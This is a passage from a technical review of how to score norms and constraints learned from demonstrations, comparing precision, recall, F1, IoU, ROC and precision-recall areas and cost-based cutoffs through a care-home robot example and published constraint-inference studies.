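| Count them as truly permitted | 40 / 90 = 44% | 40 / 50 = 80% |
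| Leave them out | 40 / 60 = 67% | 40 / 50 = 80% |

It is usually best to leave impossible state-action pairs out of the score, because classifying them has no effect on the robot's behaviour. Scobee and Sastry put engine limits and speed limits into one constraint set, so they in effect count impossible pairs as forbidden. Li and colleagues avoid this confusion by keeping forbidden moves possible.

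An algorithm can learn a false prohibition when real prohibitions block every route to a permitted place. In Oren and Meneguzzi's example, square (0,0) of a grid can be reached only through squares (0,1) and (1,1). If both are forbidden, nobody ever visits (0,0), and the algorithm lists it as forbidden too. Oren and Meneguzzi regard this as harmless in practice because an agent that obeys the norm cannot get there, which is true if the agent starts elsewhere and the norm never changes. But a robot might wrongly learn that a store cupboard is forbidden because it opens only onto a lounge that is closed to robots. If the home later opens the lounge, the robot will still refuse to enter the cupboard.

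The algorithm can also infer a false prohibition when people avoid an action because it is inconvenient, as Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge. If staff never carry trays through the garden because it is a long walk, the garden route still counts as an alternative plan that nobody used, so it looks forbidden. A second version of the algorithm, for societies where people sometimes break the norms, counts the evidence for and against each possible prohibition. It accepts any prohibition with no evidence against it, even if there is none in its favour, so it treats anything that nobody has done as forbidden. It is hard to know how often these errors would occur, because the only test Oren and Meneguzzi mention is an unpublished simulation of drivers on a road network. They report that the algorithm found the prohibitions and obligations when every driver complied, and that it produced many false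 obligations when it had few journeys to learn from, but they give no error rates.

Methods that use the nominal reward avoid this error, but they would also miss a real ban on trays in the garden, as Scobee and Sastry's method missed the ban on diagonal moves. The demonstrations would look the same with or without the ban, so no method could have learned it from them alone. Missing it is still an error and lowers recall. A tester can make the score more informative by also reporting recall for only the prohibitions that reduced the demonstrators' reward.

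*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) models norms and desires as alternative causes of an action and infers both together. This allows for the possibility that people avoid the garden because they dislike the walk rather than because it is forbidden. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (2016) learns from violations as well as compliance, and needed fewer observations than existing methods. Violations are informative because they show that an action is possible and that somebody had a reason to take it.

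### Direct and derived prohibitions

Some actions are forbidden only because of where they lead. When Scobee and Sastry add a constraint to their model, they delete the forbidden actions from each state. This can leave a state with no permitted action, so an agent that arrives there must break the norm. They also forbid any action that is certain to lead to such a state. That may leave another state with no permitted action, so they repeat the procedure until there are no more actions to forbid.

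Suppose the care home bans its robot from taking any of the four actions available in the treatment room. The robot can enter that room only through a small lobby, whose outer door locks behind it. In the lobby, the robot can wait or go on into the treatment room, and the norm forbids waiting because it would block a fire exit. That makes five direct prohibitions. Going on into the treatment room is also forbidden, because it leads to a state with no permitted action. The lobby now has no permitted action either, so the robot must not enter it from the corridor. The full set contains seven forbidden state-action pairs. If breaking a direct prohibition counts as failure, the procedure has found the backward reachable tube by working back from the treatment room one step at a time.

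A learner that finds only the five direct prohibitions has a recall of 5/7, or 71%, if the tester uses the full set of seven as the truth. A learner that finds all seven has a precision of 71% if the tester uses only the direct ones. Both would score 100% if the tester first expanded the learned and true norms in the same way. But expansion can also turn one missed prohibition into two. If a learner misses only the ban on waiting in the lobby, its expanded norm also permits entering the lobby, because an action there is still permitted. Recall then falls from 4/5 before expansion to 5/7 after it.

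Chance makes derived prohibitions harder to define. Suppose the corridor floor is slippery, and a shortcut along it has a 20% chance of sending the robot into the lobby. For cases like this, Scobee and Sastry suggest assuming that people show a learner only the runs that went well. The shortcut then stays permitted but appears less often in the record. If the robot chose the shortcut half the time and a safe route the other half, the shortcut would account for 0.4 / 0.9, or 44%, of the recorded choices. Under the worst-case definition of the tube, the same shortcut is forbidden because the robot might slip. Scobee and Sastry say that their adjustment describes how the demonstrations would look rather than how the system actually behaves, so a tester can't use it to determine how much risk the norm allows and has to set that limit separately.

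### Rules and the actions they forbid

If the learned norm is a list of rules, the tester can score either the rules or the actions they forbid. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* scores the rules. In a simulated world with apple trees and a river that gets dirty, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan had a learner watch three experienced agents for 300 steps. The learner considered 68 possible rules and counted a rule as learned once its probability reached 0.95. The table gives the average precision and recall when the experienced agents followed five of the rules and when they followed one.

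| Steps watched | Precision, five rules | Recall, five rules | Precision, one rule | Recall, one rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 150 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 225 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| 300 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.57 |

With five rules in force, the final averages correspond to a list of roughly 13 learned rules, about four of them correct. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan examined individual runs and found two main reasons for the low precision. One was that many candidate rules overlapped. If more than 40% of the river is dirty, then more than 30% is too, so rules that mention these two levels often apply at the same time. The learner updated its belief in each rule separately, so when one rule explained the agents' behaviour, the other could still get credit for the same observations.

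The other reason was that some situations rarely arose. The learner inferred a ban on moving when more than 55% of the river was dirty, although the agents had no such rule. They cleaned the river regularly, so it never got that dirty. This ban wrongly forbids permitted actions, whereas an overlapping rule may forbid nothing new. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan did not report how many errors were of each kind, so we can infer little from the precision of 0.32 about how many actions the learner wrongly forbade.

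Suppose the true norm has a single rule, "do not enter the kitchen while the hob is on", which forbids 20 state-action pairs. A robot learns that rule and also "do not enter the kitchen while the hob is on and someone is cooking", which forbids 12 of the same 20 pairs. Only one of the two learned rules is in the true norm, so rule precision is 50%. But together the two rules forbid exactly the 20 pairs that the true norm forbids, so action precision is 100%.

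Rule precision can also be higher than action precision. If nine correct rules forbid one pair each and a tenth rule wrongly forbids 91 permitted pairs, rule precision is 90% and action precision is 9%. Rule scores also depend on how the rules are worded. If the tester accepted only exact matches, a robot that learned the kitchen rule as two rules, one for daytime and one for night, would score zero on both precision and recall, even though all its verdicts would be correct.

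To score an obligation by action, a tester first has to derive prohibitions from its deadline. One rule in the experiment required cleaners to clean the river within 20 steps once more than 30% of it was dirty. A cleaner may do something else at first, and other actions become forbidden only when there is just enough time left to finish the job. The state therefore has to include the time since the obligation began.

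The action score is more useful than the rule score for predicting what a robot will do. The rule score matters when people intend to read or edit the list of rules. Suppose the care home decides that its robot may enter the kitchen while the hob is on, and someone deletes the first kitchen rule. The second kitchen rule will still forbid 12 pairs that the care home now permits.

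## Precision and recall of the forbidden set

The care-home robot's norm has a precision of 67% and a recall of 80%. Whether that is good enough, or better than some other norm, depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

### What each error costs

A false prohibition restricts the robot for no reason. This does little harm if the robot can do the job another way. A robot that wrongly refuses to cross an empty lounge travels a few metres further, but one that wrongly refuses to enter the only corridor to a bedroom can't deliver the resident's tray. A missed prohibition lets the robot do something wrong, such as changing the channel while residents are watching, but it does harm only if the robot has a reason to take that action. Missed prohibitions are also easier to notice. Residents will complain about the channel, but the robot could avoid a permitted action for years without anyone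 noticing.

Suppose one missed prohibition does as much harm as w false ones. The robot's norm makes 20 false prohibitions and misses 10 real ones, so its total harm is 20 + 10w, measured in units of one false prohibition. A more cautious norm might forbid 120 pairs, of which 49 are truly forbidden. It makes 71 false prohibitions and misses one real one, so its total harm is 71 + w. The cautious norm is better if w is above 51/9, or about 5.7.

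A tester who knew w could compare weighted errors like these. But w is usually unknown, and a single summary figure then assumes a value that nobody chose. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) reports the normalised Hamming distance, which is the share of entries on which the learned and true constraints differ. For yes-or-no verdicts, this distance is one minus accuracy, so it treats both kinds of error as equally bad (w = 1). In a task with two mobile robot arms, it fell from 0.190 after one demonstration to 0.009 after eight. A distance of 0.009 leaves little room for errors of either kind, but 0.190 could describe a robot that refuses far too much or one that permits far too much.

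### F1, IoU and balanced accuracy

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays closer to the smaller of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 40 / (2 × 40 + 20 + 10) = 73%

Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, describes F1 more visually as the size of the overlap between two sets divided by their average size. The learned norm forbids 60 pairs and the true norm forbids 50, so their average size is 55. They share 40 pairs, so F1 is 40/55, or about 0.73.

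Intersection over union, or IoU, is the measure that Zhang and colleagues used on their mazes:

IoU = correct prohibitions / (correct prohibitions + false prohibitions + missed prohibitions) = 40 / 70 = 57%

Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure*, show that intersection over union (IoU) equals F1 / (2 − F1). IoU rises whenever F1 rises, so the two measures always rank norms in the same order, and reporting both adds no information. IoU is easier to explain, as the share of pairs forbidden by either norm that are forbidden by both.

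Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and the share of truly permitted pairs that the learned norm permits:

balanced accuracy = (40/50 + 930/950) / 2 = (80% + 97.9%) / 2 = 88.9%

Ordinary accuracy averages the same two shares but weights each by the number of pairs in its class, as Powers points out. The table compares the robot's norm with the cautious norm and with two norms that involve no learning.

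| Norm | False prohibitions | Missed prohibitions | Accuracy | F1 | IoU | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's norm | 20 | 10 | 97.0% | 72.7% | 57.1% | 88.9% |
| Cautious norm | 71 | 1 | 92.8% | 57.6% | 40.5% | 95.3% |
| Forbid nothing | 0 | 50 | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Forbid everything | 950 | 0 | 5.0% | 9.5% | 5.0% | 50.0% |

The robot's norm scores higher on F1 and IoU, while the cautious norm scores higher on balanced accuracy. F1 and IoU measure how closely the learned forbidden set matches the true one, and they ignore correct permissions. Balanced accuracy is the chance of a correct verdict when the query is equally likely to come from the truly forbidden pairs or the truly permitted ones. One missed prohibition then counts as an error on 1/50 of a class and one false prohibition as an error on only 1/950, so balanced accuracy in effect sets w at 19. That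 weight might suit a robot that handles medicines, but it comes from the sizes of the two classes rather than a judgement of harm.

A tester who wants F1 to take harm into account can use a weighted version, which counts each missed prohibition β² times:

F_β = (1 + β²) × correct / ((1 + β²) × correct + β² × missed + false)

With β = 3, the robot's norm scores 78% and the cautious norm 86%, so the order reverses.

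Powers thinks F1 is unsuitable for most purposes, partly because a program can get a high F1 by always choosing the more common label. If "water" is a noun 90% of the time and a language program always labels it a noun, the program has a recall of 100%, a precision of 90% and an F1 of 95% for nouns, although it never finds a verb. In the care home, a norm that forbids everything would have a lower F1, because forbidden pairs are rare. But if the tester made "permitted" the positive class, the norm that forbids nothing would have an F1 of 97%, just below the robot's 98%.

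Some papers treat the permitted set as the positive class. *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement* (2025) calculates precision and recall over valid solutions, so admitting an invalid solution lowers precision and rejecting a valid one lowers recall. For the care-home robot, this convention gives a precision of 98.9% and a recall of 97.9%. Anyone comparing published scores should therefore first check which class is positive.

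Powers also warns against averaging F1 scores. Suppose a norm catches both of the forbidden pairs in one room and none of the 48 in another, with no false prohibitions. The F1 scores are 100% and 0%, which average 50%. If the tester adds up the counts from both rooms before computing F1, the score is 4/52, or about 8%.

### Accuracy and F1 when labels are scarce

Tan and colleagues' ownership experiment shows how far accuracy and F1 can diverge. Three simulated people owned five blocks each, and another five blocks had no owner. The true norm forbade throwing away any block that had an owner, picking up the second person's blocks, and collecting red blocks. A robot received the correct permissions for some blocks and had to work out rules that covered all of them. Tan and colleagues scored each of the three actions separately, then averaged the scores across actions and 100 trials. In half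 of the conditions the robot knew who owned what, and in the rest it was only 40% to 80% certain.

| Permissions provided | Accuracy, owners known | F1, owners known | Accuracy, owners uncertain | F1, owners uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.889 | 0.840 |
| Half | 0.945 | 0.875 | 0.842 | 0.724 |
| A quarter | 0.787 | 0.523 | 0.761 | 0.519 |

With every permission and known owners, accuracy and F1 are equal. With a quarter of the permissions, accuracy falls by 0.208 and F1 by 0.472. Uncertainty about owners lowers F1 considerably when there are many permissions but hardly at all when there are few, presumably because the shortage of examples is then the main problem.

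Accuracy stays high because even a robot with no rules is right 58.3% of the time, the baseline that Tan and colleagues report. The rules forbid throwing away 15 of the 20 blocks, picking up 5 and, on average, collecting 5. A robot with no rules permits all of these actions, so it gets 25 of the 60 queries wrong.

F1 has no such floor and can fall to zero when the sample is small. A quarter of the permissions covers five blocks. If these are drawn at random, there is a 19% chance that none belongs to the second person. The robot then has no example of a forbidden pick-up from which to learn a rule, so it scores 75% for accuracy on that action and zero for F1. With half of the permissions, the chance of drawing none of the second person's blocks is under 2%.

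The averaging that Powers warns about probably exaggerates the drop. An accuracy of 0.787 means about 21% of verdicts were wrong, while about 42% of queries were truly forbidden. Even if every error was a missed prohibition, pooling the counts from all actions and trials would give an F1 of 0.66. The reported 0.523 is lower because it averages in very low scores from some actions and trials. This average is useful if one bad rule could ruin the robot's work, but it understates how many forbidden actions were caught overall.

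### Precision without recall in a grid world

Scobee and Sastry evaluated their learned constraints with a single error rate, which does not measure recall. Their main test used a grid of 9 by 9 squares, some of them marked green or blue. Agents travelled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, could move to any of the eight neighbouring squares, and received a higher reward for shorter routes. The true norm could forbid a square, a direction of movement or a marking. Scobee and Sastry generated 100 demonstrations from agents that obeyed the norm and usually took a good route. In their model, the probability of a permitted trajectory is proportional to e to the power of its reward.

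The method starts with no constraints and adds one at a time. For each square, direction and marking, it calculates p, the share of trajectories expected under the current model that would break a ban on it. It discards any ban that a demonstration breaks, then adds the remaining one with the largest p. Each added constraint therefore bans something that agents would often do under the current model but never do in the demonstrations. Choosing one constraint at a time is much quicker than testing every combination. Scobee and Sastry proved that, after two rounds, the chosen constraints exclude at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair would, and that the guarantee never falls below 63% however many rounds follow.

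Scobee and Sastry's method stops adding constraints when the next one would reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence by no more than a threshold, which they set at 0.1. The divergence measures how far the trajectories predicted by the model are from the recorded ones. Let p be the share of predicted trajectories that break the new constraint. No demonstration breaks it, so adding it divides the probability of each demonstration by 1 − p, and the divergence falls by −ln(1 − p). This exceeds 0.1 only if p is above 9.5%, so the method never adds a constraint that would affect fewer than about one in ten expected trajectories. That is why it missed the ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, and more demonstrations would not have helped.

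More demonstrations reduce false prohibitions. If agents who obey the norm cross a permitted square on 10% of their journeys, the chance that no demonstration crosses it is 35% with 10 demonstrations and about 0.003% with 100. Scobee and Sastry varied the number of demonstrations and the threshold, averaging 10 runs for each combination. As this would suggest, false prohibitions became rarer with more demonstrations and more common with lower thresholds. With fewer than 10 demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model matched the recorded trajectories very closely but many of its constraints were wrong, so a close match to the demonstrations is poor evidence that the norm is right.

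Their "false positive rate" is one minus precision, and it counts constraints rather than state-action pairs. A ban on one square covers at most eight pairs, while the missed ban on one diagonal move covers 64, because that move stays on the grid from 64 squares. Counting pairs could therefore give very different figures for both precision and recall.

The test with 16 volunteers used the same method. Scobee and Sastry first recorded people crossing an empty floor and learned the nominal reward from those recordings. They then put down an obstacle, recorded people walking round it, and divided the floor into squares one foot wide. The method missed some of the obstacle's squares and wrongly marked three others. A lower threshold would have found more of the obstacle's squares, but could also have wrongly marked more squares outside it. The missed squares hardly mattered for that one journey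 because, as Scobee and Sastry note, the squares the method did find were enough to make every part of the obstacle an unlikely place to walk.

### Whether missed prohibitions should count

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, argue that testers should not count missed prohibitions at all. Their method learns a penalty for each square, direction and colour, then converts the penalties into probabilities that something is forbidden. They tested it on Scobee and Sastry's grid and reported only false prohibitions, partly so that they could compare the results directly. Their other reason is an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

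1. Demonstrations show what people do on reasonable routes to their goals.
2. Some forbidden squares may be nowhere near a reasonable route, such as a blocked patch in the upper left of the grid when everyone is travelling along the bottom.
3. The demonstrations would look the same whether or not those squares were blocked, so nobody could learn from them that they are.
4. A method that looks for the smallest set of constraints will leave such squares permitted, and each one will count as a missed prohibition.
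5. The rate of missed prohibitions is therefore not a meaningful measure of the method.

The first two steps are clearly right, and other work supports them. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extended the greedy method to agents whose actions don't always have the intended effect, and tested it on 100 simulated demonstrations. The fifth constraint the method chose was real, but the sixth was a mistake at the edge of the area the demonstrations covered, while real constraints outside that area remained undiscovered. Forcing a method to keep looking for those constraints may only lower its precision.

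The third step is too strong. It holds if the learner must judge each square separately, but many norms concern features that places share. If agents avoid every red square near their route, a learner that considers colours can infer that red squares in the far corner are forbidden too. Glazier and colleagues' method can learn penalties for colours in this way.

The conclusion is also too broad, because the argument justifies ignoring at most the missed prohibitions in the far corner. Leaving out recall means ignoring every missed prohibition, including a wall across the most direct route. If only false prohibitions count, a norm that forbids nothing gets a perfect score. Glazier and colleagues ran into a mild form of this problem when they required a probability above 0.7 before treating something as forbidden. The rate of false prohibitions fell, but the predicted behaviour matched the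 demonstrations less well because the norm left out too many constraints. They noticed because they also reported the KL divergence, which can reveal a missed prohibition if that prohibition affects the journeys in the demonstrations.

A year earlier, the same group (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues) had counted both errors in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021), which presented the same learning method and tested it on random grids with six forbidden squares and the start and goal at least eight moves apart. Missed prohibitions fell sharply as the number of demonstrations grew, so they did not depend only on where the forbidden squares were. The method also rarely gave a real constraint too low a probability. One reason for caution is that each action had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random move. These moves probably took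 agents to places they had no reason to visit, so demonstrators who never slipped would reveal less.

Even if the missed prohibitions are undetectable, they matter when someone uses the norm for another task. A robot that learned by watching tray deliveries may not have learned that the treatment room is forbidden, because no tray ever goes there. If the home then asks it to collect laundry, missing that ban becomes dangerous. Such reuse is common. Qadri and colleagues describe use in new tasks as one of the main hopes for learned constraints, and Cho and colleagues tested theirs in newly generated environments. Glazier and colleagues transferred constraints from one grid to another with a different start, goal and layout. Over 50 such grids, a learner that began with the old constraints earned more reward and learned faster than one that began from scratch.

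A low recall can mean either that the method overlooked good evidence of prohibitions or that the demonstrations contained none. This ambiguity matters less when testers compare methods on the same demonstrations, because undetectable prohibitions lower every method's recall equally unless a method happens to guess some of them. To judge a single method, a tester should report recall both for all prohibitions and for only those that the demonstrations could have revealed.

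### Prohibitions that the demonstrations could reveal

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, provide a way to define that second group. Like Zhang and colleagues, they reason from forgone reward. If demonstrators take the permitted route with the highest reward, any physically possible route with a higher reward must break the norm somewhere. The learner collects these higher-reward routes and considers every possible forbidden set that includes at least one square on each of them but none of the demonstrated squares. A square is certain to be forbidden if it belongs to every such set. The learner checks this by assuming that the square is permitted and seeing whether any such set remains.

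They illustrate this with a 5-by-5 grid and a U-shaped forbidden region. Before any demonstrations, there are 2²⁵ possible forbidden sets, or about 34 million. The table gives the number that remain.

| Demonstrations | Using only the demonstrated routes | Also using the cheaper routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The 256 sets in the last row are all the combinations of the eight squares that nobody visited. One of them is the empty set, so the demonstrated routes alone do not prove that anything is forbidden. Adding the cheaper routes leaves three sets. All three include the same six squares, and each also includes at least one of the other two. No further journey could show whether only one of those two is forbidden or both are, because every cheaper route through one of them also passes through another square whose status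 is in doubt. If the true norm forbids all eight squares, a learner that forbids only the six certain ones has a recall of 75% overall and 100% on the squares that the data could show to be forbidden.

Chou and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, demonstrations can reveal only the outer shell of a forbidden region. To be sure that a particular state on a route is forbidden, the learner must know that all the others on the route are permitted. These include the states immediately before and after it, so the forbidden state must be within one step of permitted ground. The shell therefore gets thinner as the steps get shorter. Parts of the shell may stay hidden too. If the demonstrator minimizes only distance, for example, squares along a long straight edge can be impossible to identify, because no shortcut passes through only one of them.

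The kind of norm a learner considers also affects what it can learn from the data. In another test, a robot had to cross hilly ground where it would slip on any slope of 0.05 or more. Chou and colleagues had their method look for a limit on slope instead of a list of forbidden places, and it found the exact limit from one demonstration. That limit also applies to steep ground the demonstrator never went near, so demonstrations can provide information about distant places.

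A prohibition counts as one that the data could reveal if every norm of the kind under consideration that fits the demonstrations includes it. The tester knows the true norm, so only the truly forbidden pairs need checking. Suppose that 36 of the 50 forbidden pairs in the care home pass this check, and that the robot correctly identifies 40 of the 50, including 35 of those 36. Its recall is 80% overall, 97% for the prohibitions that the data could reveal, and 36% (5 of 14) for the rest. The robot learned nearly everything it could have from these demonstrations, so it needs different demonstrations rather than a better method. If another robot had the same overall recall but found only 26 of the 36, its method would be the first thing to examine.

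The definition is strict, and it gets stricter when demonstrators don't always choose the best route. If they sometimes take routes that are 10% worse on the task's objective than the best permitted one, a route only 5% better than theirs may also be permitted, so their not taking it doesn't prove that it is forbidden. In a driving simulator, Chou and colleagues treated routes more than 10% better than the driver's as certainly forbidden and gave the others a probability that depended on how much better they were. Their errors were largest in this test. A tester using human demonstrations would need a similar rule, such as counting a prohibition as one that the data could reveal if its probability exceeds 95%, and should report the threshold used.

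A learner can recover more of a norm from better evidence. In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, two robots handle an object together, and a learner tries to infer the constraints on one of them. The paper reports that with two fixed arms, also recording the other robot's responses roughly halved the error. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) compared an active learning method for choosing demonstrations with random sampling, on a simulated vehicle and a simulated seven-joint arm. The active method made fewer false prohibitions and missed fewer real ones.

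## Setting the threshold for graded outputs

The tester must set a cutoff to turn a graded output into a verdict. Raising the cutoff produces fewer false prohibitions but misses more real ones.

In this example, a learned norm scores ten state-action pairs between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the pair is more likely to be forbidden. The four truly forbidden pairs score 0.95, 0.85, 0.65 and 0.40. The six permitted pairs score 0.70, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

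| Cutoff | Correct prohibitions | False prohibitions | Missed prohibitions | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 75% | 75% | 17% |
| 0.35 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 67% | 100% | 33% |

No cutoff gives 100% for both precision and recall, because the permitted pair at 0.70 scores higher than two of the forbidden ones.

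### Curves over every cutoff

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every cutoff. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate. Lowering the cutoff never reduces recall or the false positive rate, so the ROC curve never falls. Precision, however, can rise or fall. In the example, it drops from 100% to 67% when the cutoff falls below 0.70, then rises to 75% when the cutoff is low enough to include the forbidden pair at 0.65.

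The area under each curve summarises it in one number. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen forbidden pair scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted one. Here the forbidden pair scores higher in 21 of the 24 combinations, or 0.875. A common estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve averages the precision with the threshold set at each forbidden pair's score, which gives (100% + 100% + 75% + 67%) / 4, or 0.854. Random scores would give about 0.5 for the ROC area and, in a large sample, about 0.4 for the precision-recall area, which is the share of pairs that are forbidden.

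Two norms with the same ROC area can perform differently at the cutoff a robot will use. A second norm might give its highest score to a forbidden pair, its next highest to a permitted pair, and the next three to the remaining forbidden pairs. Its ROC area is also 0.875. It can catch all four forbidden pairs with one false prohibition, whereas the first norm needs two. But if the tester tolerates no false prohibitions, the first norm catches two forbidden pairs and the second only one. The precision-recall area is higher for the first norm, at 0.854 compared with 0.804. *Resolving power* (2023) explains that the two areas always rank norms in the same order when one norm's curve lies above the other's throughout. They can disagree when the curves cross, and the precision-recall area then favours the norm that does better at low false positive rates.

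McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show that it is wrong to recommend the precision-recall area whenever positives are rare, as many papers and courses do. Forbidden actions are usually rare, so the finding matters here. The paper compares how much the ROC area and the precision-recall area improve when a permitted pair scored just above a forbidden one swaps places with it. In the first norm, swapping either the pairs at 0.70 and 0.65 or the pairs at 0.50 and 0.40 raises the ROC area to 0.917. The precision-recall area rises to 0.917 for the higher swap but only to 0.888 for the lower one. It always rises more for corrections near the top of the ranking, however rare the positives are. That suits a tester who mainly wants to avoid false prohibitions. When missed prohibitions are the worse error, corrections near the bottom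 matter more, because a cautious cutoff will fall there.

McDermott and colleagues also found that the precision-recall area favours groups in which positives are more common. In one simulation, 5% of cases were positive in one group and 1% in the other. Repeatedly choosing the random change that gave the highest precision-recall area improved the scores in the first group and worsened them in the second. In the care home, a developer who selected norms this way might choose one that is accurate in the treatment room, where many actions are forbidden, but inaccurate in the lounge, where few are.

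Both areas depend only on the order of the scores. If every score in the example were halved, the areas would stay the same, but a robot that forbids any action scored above 0.5 would forbid nothing.

### A cutoff based on the costs of errors

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a general rule for turning probabilities into decisions, which is to choose the class with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that a query is truly forbidden, C_false the cost of a false prohibition and C_missed the cost of a missed one, with correct verdicts costing nothing. Forbidding the query is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Permitting it has an expected cost of p × C_missed. Forbidding is cheaper when

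(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_missed,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed).

If the two errors are equally bad, the cutoff is 0.5. If a missed prohibition is nine times as bad as the other error, the cutoff is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. How bad each error is can vary by query. In a credit card fraud example in the documentation for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the cost depends on the transaction amount. A care home might use a cutoff of 0.01 for handing out medicines and 0.5 for changing the television channel.

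On the ten pairs, a cutoff of 0.1 forbids eight, four of them wrongly, for a total loss of 4 in units of one false prohibition. A cutoff of 0.35 would reduce the loss to 2, but 0.1 is still the better choice if the scores are accurate probabilities. The difference comes from the permitted pairs scored 0.30 and 0.20. Permitting both would give an average loss of (0.30 + 0.20) × 9 = 4.5, and forbidding both would give 0.70 + 0.80 = 1.5. There was a 56% chance that both would turn out to be permitted, as they did here, but the losses in the other 44% of cases are large enough to justify forbidding both.

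This argument works only if the scores are calibrated, so that about 20% of the queries with a score of 0.2 are forbidden, and likewise for every other score. Suppose a network's output is the square of the true probability. A query with a 20% chance of being forbidden then scores 0.04, and the robot goes ahead, with an expected loss of 1.8 instead of the 0.8 it would have if it held back. Squaring keeps the scores in the same order, so the problem wouldn't show in either curve. A tester can find it by grouping queries with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with the share of its queries that are forbidden.

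Bayesian methods produce probabilities directly. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, infer a probability distribution over possible constraints. The probability that a pair is forbidden is then the total probability of the constraints that forbid it. These probabilities are only as well calibrated as the model of the demonstrators used to infer them.

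The later method in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* avoids a cutoff on penalty size. It gives each feature of a state a penalty weight and an on/off indicator of whether the feature is a constraint, then returns the most probable values it finds. In a navigation task with four features, it correctly identified the two that were constraints, while a version without indicators penalized features that should have had no penalty. However, the indicators provide no way to treat one kind of error as worse than the other, and the penalty sizes still require tuning. The researchers adjusted the margins between groups of good, bad and very bad demonstrations until the gaps matched what an expert had told them.

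### From a penalty to a probability

Most methods that learn a reward or a cost give a penalty rather than a probability. Glazier and colleagues convert one into the other in their method, which they call MESC-IRL. Their main reason is that penalties from different environments may be on different scales. The conversion has three steps:

1. Subtract the learned reward from the nominal reward to get the penalty for each transition.
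2. Calculate the standard deviation of the nominal rewards, σ_N, and of the learned rewards, σ_C, then pool them: σ = √((σ_N² + σ_C²) / 2).
3. Put the penalty through a logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, centred on σ:

ζ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(penalty − σ)/σ)).

The result, ζ, is the estimated probability that the transition is forbidden. If σ_N is 2 and σ_C is 14, then σ is 10, which gives the following values.

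| Penalty | ζ | Verdict at a cutoff of 0.6 | Verdict at a cutoff of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | Permitted | Permitted |
| 10 | 0.50 | Permitted | Permitted |
| 16 | 0.65 | Forbidden | Permitted |
| 50 | 0.98 | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Multiplying all the rewards by ten would multiply both the penalties and σ by ten and leave ζ unchanged, so the conversion solves the problem of scale. The formula also works for a single feature. Their grids have 81 features for squares, eight for directions and three for colours, and applying the formula to the penalty for blue gives the probability that blue squares are forbidden.

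There is little reason to expect these probabilities to be calibrated. Even a transition with no penalty gets a probability of 0.27, so the cost-based cutoff of 0.1 would forbid everything. The probability also depends on unrelated parts of the norm. If the robot learned a severe prohibition elsewhere that raised σ_C from 14 to about 28, σ would double to 20, and the probability for a penalty of 16 would fall from 0.65 to 0.45 without any new evidence about that transition. It is safer to read ζ as a rescaled penalty. A cutoff of 0.6 then forbids transitions with a penalty of at least 1.41σ, and a cutoff of 0.7 forbids those with at least 1.85σ.

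Glazier and colleagues tried several cutoffs on Scobee and Sastry's grid, using ten independent sets of 100 demonstrations. They judged 0.6 the best because 0.7 left out too many constraints. At 0.6, the predicted behaviour matched the demonstrations about as well as the behaviour predicted by the best version of Scobee and Sastry's method.

For norms made of penalties rather than bans, they replaced the cutoff with a tolerance, χ. They converted the true penalties to probabilities in the same way as the learned ones. A learned constraint counts as a false prohibition only if the true norm has no constraint there and the learned probability exceeds the true one by more than χ. A transition with no true penalty has a converted probability of 0.27, so χ = 0.2 amounts to a cutoff of about 0.47 on the learned probability. They report that with this tolerance, the method almost never added a constraint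 that did not exist, even with few demonstrations. They chose 0.2 because it gave the fewest false prohibitions, but a larger tolerance can only remove errors from the count, so the low rate partly reflects a lenient test.

### Demonstrations as labelled permitted data

The outputs of a constraint network need a different kind of correction if the network learned by comparing demonstrations with an agent's own behaviour. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, start from the fact that every state in a demonstration is permitted, while a policy that earns more reward than the demonstrator visits an unknown mixture of permitted and forbidden states. Learning from one labelled class and an unlabelled mixture is called positive-unlabelled learning. The labelled, or positive, class here is "permitted", whereas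 the positive class for precision and recall is "forbidden".

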